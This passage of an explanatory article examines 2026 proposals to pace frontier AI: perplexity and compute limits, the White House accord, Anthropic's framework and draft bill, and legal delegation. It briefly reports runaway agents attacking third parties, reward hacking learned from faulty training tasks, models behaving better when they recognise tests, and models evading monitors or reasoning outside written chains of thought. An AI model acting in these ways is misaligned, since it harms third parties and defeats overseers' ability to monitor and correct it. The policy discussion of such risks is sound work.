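Altman and Brockman endorsed the approach eight days later, in a statement of 30 November. They propose limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ.

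They gave no figure for the first limit and did not explain how to turn perplexity into a comparison with people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they also did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. Outsiders cannot check the existing figures, which OpenAI measures on its own code. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Pachocki had called earlier in 2026 for an international body that could slow frontier development. The November statement does not propose one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman described the plan as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

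These omissions weaken OpenAI's argument. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. A common numerical limit would leave them just as uncertain about rivals if no one verified compliance. They also write that society must decide how far AI should exceed people, but their statement gives the public no part in setting the limit.

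Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. Amodei has asked for a waiver so that companies can coordinate. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI until March and now chair of the president's science and technology council, rejects the idea. He accuses the companies of wanting to "form a cartel" and tells them to slow down on their own if they think it necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

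### From company practice to law

In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a path from voluntary commitments to law. Companies, governments and civil society groups would publish if-then commitments over the next one to two years and learn which tests and safeguards worked. Standards bodies would then write formal standards, and outside auditors would check compliance. Legislators could regulate once the practices had matured, conceivably after about two years.

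By that schedule, they could be starting about now. The American state laws that require developers to publish and follow their own frameworks resemble an intermediate stage, since they make each company's limits binding without setting a common one. Guidance can also carry weight in court, because a judge or jury in a negligence case may treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

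Critics can object that voluntary practice delays legislation, because politicians who do not want a law can point to the companies' promises. Karnofsky would reply that legislators who act before anyone has tried the tests risk making the wrong ones compulsory. It is harder to say how long the voluntary stage should last, and the agreement that companies signed in September has no date for ending it.

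### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed this agreement on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives: Amodei of Anthropic, Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

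Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
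3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that repairs happen.

None of these layers contains a numerical limit. The companies promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so numbers could come later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is currently no common auditor or single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass audits that use different criteria. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objects that companies can "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

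Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no offence or fine and gives the government no new power to block a model, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explains, though the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. The administration also changed position by supporting outside evaluators, whose assessments Sacks had dismissed as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

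The administration prefers self-policing partly because of competition with China. Sacks told CBS News that Chinese developers would race ahead if American ones paused, as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported. He also predicts that an agency with power to approve models would leave them in a queue.

Sacks thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he tells them that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and that unpredictable models do badly in the market. The European Union is increasing companies' exposure to liability. From 9 December 2026, Constantin reports, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will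 not have to prove carelessness.

An opinion piece in The New Indian Express answers that OpenAI's runaway agents attacked third parties this summer. The victims were not customers, so they could not punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. They could sue, but only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. Liability works better for frequent, moderate harms than for the rare disasters that worry supporters of a cap most.

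### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He reasoned that a few companies with much at stake will work harder for influence than a large public whose members each lose a little.

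One of Stigler's examples was a set of numerical limits in law, the caps that American states put on truck weights in the early 1930s. He found that the caps were higher where roads were better, as an engineer would expect, but also where farmers had more trucks and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks.

A legal limit on AI could similarly favour the leading developers. A cap just above today's best models would let the leaders keep them while stopping newcomers from overtaking. Large companies could also afford an approval process more easily than small ones. Sacks raised this objection to a proposal for a "FINRA for AI", named after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American brokerage firms must join. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as predicting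 "pure regulatory capture", because the supposed self-regulator would report to the government and approve models before release.

According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company stopped the proposal in August with three phone calls to the president, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. In the same month, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy of the government's rules, after leading companies had met officials at the White House.

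Voluntary guidance does not avoid the problem of capture, because companies that write their own rules don't need to lobby anyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why Amodei should help set the pace when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader may lose less than its rivals if everyone slows down. OpenAI's proposal invites similar suspicion, because the company would help set a limit based on a measure it has spent years learning to improve. The New Indian Express piece adds that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas AI companies choose and hire their own evaluators. It also reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which a government captured by the company would be unlikely to do.

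Stigler's argument therefore gives little reason to prefer either guidance or law. Who pays the evaluators matters more, as does whether small developers and the public can see a proposed limit and object before it takes effect.

### No licence to lose

Doctors need a licence to practise, which a disciplinary body can revoke, and FINRA can expel a brokerage firm. Engineers and companies need no professional body's permission to train a frontier AI model. If the accord's other signatories disowned a company for breaking their standards, it would keep its chips, staff and models and lose little beyond its reputation. The company that stood to gain most from exceeding a common limit would also have the strongest reason to leave the group.

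Suppliers could come closest to expelling a developer. Nvidia, a leading maker of AI chips, signed the accord and could in principle refuse to sell to a company that broke a shared limit. But the accord does not require this, Nvidia would lose sales, and an agreement among the signatories to cut off a competitor could break antitrust law.

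## The case for a law that leaves the number to experts

A legislature can make a limit compulsory without choosing its value. The statute names the danger, the companies that must comply and the range within which the limit may move, and a qualified body picks the number and revises it as the evidence changes. People who favour this approach agree with Sanders that competing companies need a binding rule, and with Karnofsky that any number chosen today will soon be out of date. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law.

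On this view, elected politicians decide how much risk the public should bear, and experts work out which models exceed that level. Suppose Congress forbade any training run with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If every competent estimate for a run of 10^27 FLOP came out near 1 in 1,000, experts who prohibited the run would only be applying the law. But if the estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, whoever picked among them would also be deciding how much risk the public takes. The science of AI risk is young, so delegation is harder to defend here than in fields where the science is better.

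### Three ways to delegate

The most cautious design, used in California's SB 53, keeps the number in the statute and requires a regular review of it. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will cover it. The department cannot change the number, and legislators may ignore its report.

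A legislature can instead let a regulator change the number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the European Commission may amend the compute threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act, and add benchmarks, in response to developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Its amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. Elected bodies therefore keep a veto without voting on each change. The Commission had not changed the threshold by late July 2026.

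Such a power can be broad or narrow. President Biden's executive order let the Department of Commerce choose every technical condition for reporting, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency change only the compute thresholds. The original threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied unless the agency changed it. The agency could not have changed the bill's separate requirement that training cost more than $100 million. A narrow power is harder to abuse, but it is more likely to become inadequate as the technology changes. Once a run of 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the agency could not have brought it back under the law.

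The loosest design ties the law to whatever standard an outside body currently maintains, so the legal duty changes when the standard does. None of the laws described so far takes its compute number from such a body. The AI Act comes closest to this design, because developers of models with systemic risk may use a code of practice to show that they meet their duties until a formal European standard replaces it. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. But the code lets each company define the risk tiers at which it will act, so it does not set a common limit.

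### Compute as a filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute to select models for scrutiny, because it is the best measure available for that purpose. They consider it too imperfect a guide to risk to determine by itself what a developer may do. Under their proposal, a developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and submit to evaluations, and the results would help determine the safeguards. The AI Act works partly this way, because a developer above 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

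This division of labour makes mistakes less serious. A cap that catches a harmless model deprives the public of it, whereas a filter only requires the developer to evaluate it. A regulator can therefore set a filter low and accept many false alarms. Supporters of a cap can object that the real decision then depends on evaluations, which mostly take place after the developer has built the model.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

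Anthropic (2026) proposed a filter of this kind in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually, and Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. An independent evaluator would then publish its own view of the risk.

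Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, complains that 10^25 FLOP is about 1 per cent of what today's frontier models use. The revenue and spending tests address this for small companies by exempting them. They also make the compute figure nearly redundant, since almost any company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI research could exceed it.

The framework offers legislators several ways to stop a dangerous model. An agency could forbid a developer from deploying further models if, for example, the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe or had too little time to check for one. One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, which would effectively leave that decision to experts outside government. Another would require the agency to sue.

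In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Commerce officials who thought a model dangerous would have to ask a federal judge to suspend it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The bill quantifies the harm but not its probability, which a judge would have to settle case by case.

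The draft also gave experts less power over the rules than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the summer. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock, who called the agency's rulemaking power "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also by thezvi, includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language.

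### Amodei's five principles

Those newer ideas came from Amodei. In June he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration test them before release. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had concluded that testing was not enough, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. In an essay of 30 November, he turned this conclusion into five principles for a federal law. The table shows what Congress would set in the law and what it would delegate.

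| Principle | What Congress would fix | What it would leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | a duty to assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, and to disclose serious incidents | the outline does not settle who judges an assessment adequate |
| Testing and auditing | compulsory tests by an agency or licensed organisations, and a power to block models | whether a model's risk is unacceptable |
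| Embedded evaluators | roughly employee-like access to every frontier company | whether a company's safety controls work |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | a first waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days | whether to lengthen it |
| Pacing the frontier | a power to block models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards | the capability thresholds and the safeguards |

According to passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum requirements. States could mostly go further, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

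### The waiting period

Recursive self-improvement ranges from a model that writes data-filtering code to one that builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei considers the far end of this range dangerous and wants a principled place to draw the line. He would forbid companies to use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models until a waiting period had passed, probably with narrow exceptions for safety and security work. The period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days.

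The effect depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose a company needs six months to build the next generation with its existing models, and a new model would let it work 1.5 times as fast, cutting the job to four months. With a three-month wait, the company does half the work at the old speed and the other half in two months at the new speed, so the job takes five months. The wait has cost one month. If the new model tripled the speed, the job would take two months without the wait and four with it, a delay of two months. In general, as long as the wait is shorter than the job would take at the old speed:

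delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/speed-up)

A waiting period therefore slows a company only a little when AI contributes little to its research, and more as that contribution grows. This fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

Lifland (2026) models the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, an analysis for the AI Futures Project. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland likes the mechanism but would make the wait longer.

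Incremental improvements pose the hardest drafting problem. A company could make ten small improvements in a row, none of them "significant", and never have to wait. The agency would need to compare each model with the last one that went through the full wait. It would also have to decide when the wait begins, since companies can keep training a model after they start using it. A legislature would want to delegate both of these technical questions. The length of the wait is easier to put in a statute, because Congress can set a minimum and let the agency only increase it, which is the one-way lock described earlier.

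### Blocking models that outrun their safeguards

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei considered two kinds of law for his fifth principle. One would limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. The other, which he prefers, would forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. An agency would set the thresholds and the safeguards, much as Karnofsky's if-then commitments do for companies that adopt them voluntarily. Hot Air reports that the power would cover more than models that pose an imminent risk, which makes it much broader than the power in the October draft.

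Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a related scheme in which auditors halt a company whenever its argument that a model is safe doesn't convince them. Westover argues that thieves or foreign governments could steal the recipe for a dangerous model even if the company never deployed it, and that auditors relying on judgement might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Amodei's version would partly answer the first objection, because it covers training as well as deployment and would require security measures.

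Westover would limit research inputs instead, for example by banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research, or by capping the compute used for such research at 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026. An agency could administer these limits too, so the dispute is about which quantity experts should control. Lifland also prefers limits on research compute, but would still give the government a blocking power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

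### What American courts would allow

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court requires any statute that delegates discretion to an agency to include an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Court has applied this test leniently. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it unanimously upheld a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality limits at the level needed to protect public health, although Congress had given no numerical limit. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a law under which the Federal Communications Commission decides how much telephone companies must pay into a fund, and it declined to require a numerical ceiling. A law that required an agency to make the waiting period long enough for evaluators to test for listed dangers would probably pass the test.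 Given the three dissents, Congress might still add a maximum as a precaution.

Other recent doctrines make it riskier for an agency to stretch an old statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* names two as obstacles to updating regulatory definitions quickly. Under Chevron deference, courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges would now decide for themselves what a phrase like "significantly greater capabilities" means. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, which could well include halting a frontier training run.

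Careful drafting would remove much of this danger. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, and judges then check only that the agency stays within its authority and reasons properly. An AI law could state that the agency sets the number, name the measure, and specify whether the agency may raise the number, lower it or both.

Delegating to a private body is riskier. Suppose Congress made Pachocki's common limit binding on every developer as soon as the leading companies agreed on it. That law would resemble the one the Court struck down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), which let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The law would be easier to defend in court if a public agency examined the companies' number before adopting it. In the 2025 case, a private company advised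 the regulator, which kept the final decision. Federal agencies already do something similar with technical standards. Their regulations may refer only to a particular edition of an outside standard, so the government must approve each new edition before it becomes binding.

### Who would do the work

According to Hot Air, the agency Amodei has in mind is the AI safety body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute has traditionally measured and advised rather than regulated. To block training runs, the body would need inspectors and lawyers as well as scientists, and it would have to recruit the scientists from the small group that AI companies also compete to hire.

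Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Its framework would have governments fund and license evaluators, and eventually build enough expertise to take over the work. Embedded evaluators could provide some independent scrutiny sooner, because they would see what a company's staff see. But thezvi, who supports the idea, reports that companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, to protect their intellectual property. A legal right of access would help if evaluators could appeal to the agency when a company refused.

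A small, inexperienced agency could read a company's computing logs to check whether it had observed a 90-day wait. It would find it much harder to judge whether safeguards match a model's capabilities, a judgement the fifth principle requires.

### Capture and abuse of power

Hot Air argues that Anthropic and people close to it created or funded nearly all the organisations able to audit an AI company, and that a law requiring outside audits would therefore put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors. The piece relies heavily on personal connections and does not show that any evaluator has favoured Anthropic, but a small field with shared funders is still a fair concern. Anthropic's framework proposes disclosure of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before evaluators move to other jobs, a common industry fund to pay them, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators to companies.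 The October draft was weaker on this point because it let companies pay their auditors directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today.

The economist Alex Tabarrok makes a more general reply, according to UA.News: industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in public, and the public is wary of the companies. Anthropic's draft bill only partly fits this account. The company showed the draft privately to a few congressional offices, but after it leaked, the company promised to revise the provisions that would override state laws.

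A government might also use the power to punish a company it disliked. The Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Bullock thinks someone who takes safety seriously could still justify weaker rulemaking and emergency powers if they distrust the executive branch, since those are the provisions a hostile president could most easily abuse. Thezvi suspects Anthropic put its own protection ahead of public safety.

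The June suspension also supports the opposite conclusion, because it happened without any of the proposed laws. Refusing to pass one would therefore not prevent the government from intervening in AI models. A statute could require published reasons, equal treatment of models with equal capabilities, and rapid court review. But such protections can be too strong. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the October draft might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

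The waiting period is less open to favouritism than the blocking power. An agency that wanted to hurt one company could find that company's safeguards inadequate and approve those of its rivals, but lengthening a wait that applied to every frontier developer would delay the rivals too.

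## Whether one number can track the danger

A numerical limit, whoever sets it, is useful only if the number rises and falls with the danger. The limits under discussion use training compute, perplexity or tests of what a model can do. Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger, but a developer can run them only on a model that already exists.

### What training compute predicts

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows:

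loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11 per cent, a factor of 10^(−0.05). Developers use this relationship to forecast a large model's loss from those of small ones. Particular skills are harder to forecast, because a skill such as arithmetic can improve suddenly while the loss falls steadily.

Each curve also applies to one recipe, meaning a particular model design, training method and dataset. Compute is therefore a good guide to how models rank when one company trains them with the same methods, but a worse guide across companies or years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an example from 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the trend of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, but according to the research group Epoch AI, it used less than its predecessor.

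### Better algorithms

If training algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a developer will be able to do with 10^26 FLOP in three years what takes 27 times as much today:

10^26 × 3^3 = 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP

To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the legislature would have to lower its cap to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP by then.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyses more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, but the rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

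| Time for the required compute to halve | Efficiency gain per year | What a 10^26 cap would permit after three years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8 times | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP |

The answers from the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of 25. Epoch AI has since tried another method, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale and then separates gains due to extra compute from gains due to better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

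Neither study covers 2026, when algorithms may have improved faster. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms and expects it to accelerate as AI does more of the research, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The compute figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

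Most of this year's Claude models therefore fall below the compute threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" if it has trained even one model above that threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, notes that the disclosure does not rule out its largest models having used more compute. The disclosure also weakens Hot Air's complaint that Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only about 1 per cent of what frontier models use, because it is more than 10 per cent of what most of this year's Claude models used.

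McCandlish says outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for one generation and has since lowered that figure. An expert panel that had to lower a cap as algorithms improved would also struggle to estimate compute accurately unless the law made companies disclose their figures.

### Other gains that a compute count misses

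A model can also do better if it works longer on each question. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues gave an open coding model a set of real software problems. It solved 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43 per cent. Repeated attempts help most where a program can recognise a correct answer, as it often can in software and mathematics. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that does much more computation when it is used.

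Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested its effect on two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter model. One copy, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 47 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics exam. The other, trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, scored 72.6 per cent. The smaller model's own training run does not include the compute used to train R1.

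ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. The difference comes from distillation, but also from copying methods that the leaders have shown to work, hiring people who know about them, and sometimes stealing secrets. A cap that slowed the leaders would therefore slow followers to some extent too, which partly answers the fear of losing to China.

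Developers can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, reviews such improvements, including fine-tuning a model to use tools and adding software that lets it plan its work. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. So although California counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute, the fine-tuning typically adds very little, even when it makes the model much more useful.

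### What perplexity adds and what it misses

Unlike compute, perplexity reflects gains in pretraining efficiency, because a more efficient method lowers a model's perplexity without using more compute. Researchers have also found that models with the same pretraining loss perform about equally well on many tasks, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right basis for a limit but thought it much better than compute alone.

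A limit shared by all companies would still require testing their models on the same text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between a model's loss on one set of texts and its loss on another depended on the pretraining data, and much less on the model's size or design. A company that trains heavily on code could look stronger than a rival on a test of code and weaker on a test of novels, so no single formula can convert one company's figures into another's. Microsoft's AI chief has also warned that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

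*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. The set would have to be large, and it would have to stay secret because a model that had already seen the text would predict it much too well. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data, and thezvi mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the company's curve is an artefact of measurement.

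Tokenisers cause another difficulty. A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens, and different models use different ones. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, so that each has a total loss of 200. One splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

200 / 250 = 0.80 per token

200 / 200 = 1.00 per token

A limit of 0.90 per token would stop the first model and allow the second. Measuring per character solves the problem, since both models score 0.20. But the rule has to specify the unit, and existing figures may mix units. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for the change.

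Nobody knows the lowest loss that a perfect model could reach. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his own measure in the OpenAI post, and expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. The model that produced the mathematical results had a loss of 0.76. Reducing it to 0.70 would remove 23 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.50, but 55 per cent if it were 0.65. A regulator that spaced its loss limits evenly could therefore permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

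The most serious gap in a perplexity limit is that it misses gains from later training. Thezvi observes that, except in the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of this progress.

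### Kaplan's reply to OpenAI

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and assessed Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The table below sets OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports them.

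| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit anywhere between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to put a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. Readers cannot compare the heights of the two companies' curves, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

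Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to manipulate, because a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Perplexity has been a reliable measure partly because developers worked hard to lower it, and a limit would give them a reason to raise it. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch blatant cases by reading the training code and data. They are less sure about unusual design choices, which could be either evasion or honest experiments.

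The third drawback is that companies that could not pretrain stronger models would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that collects rewards by exploiting a badly designed task may carry the habit over to real work.

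Kaplan supports the warning with Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, on which lower scores are better. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning might therefore be less safe than large ones. However, four models from one company are limited evidence, and Kaplan concedes that models' growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

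A limit on pretraining could also lead to a sudden jump in progress when the limit rises or a company breaks it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's concern that companies would spend the waiting time developing better training methods. Larsen and colleagues add that thieves could steal these methods in the meantime. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

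They still support a perplexity limit. They argue that limiting one route would slow companies down even if the other stayed open, and that the industry could amend the limit as problems appeared. They would also restrict research into better pretraining algorithms. Kaplan's incentive argument is the stronger objection to their view, because a limit that moved effort from a safer method to a more dangerous one could do harm even while it slowed progress. Whether that harm would outweigh the benefit of slower progress depends on how much riskier reinforcement learning is, which the published evidence doesn't settle.

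The two companies are closer than their exchange might suggest, since Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which supports Pachocki's concern about chain-of-thought monitors.

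### Capability tests

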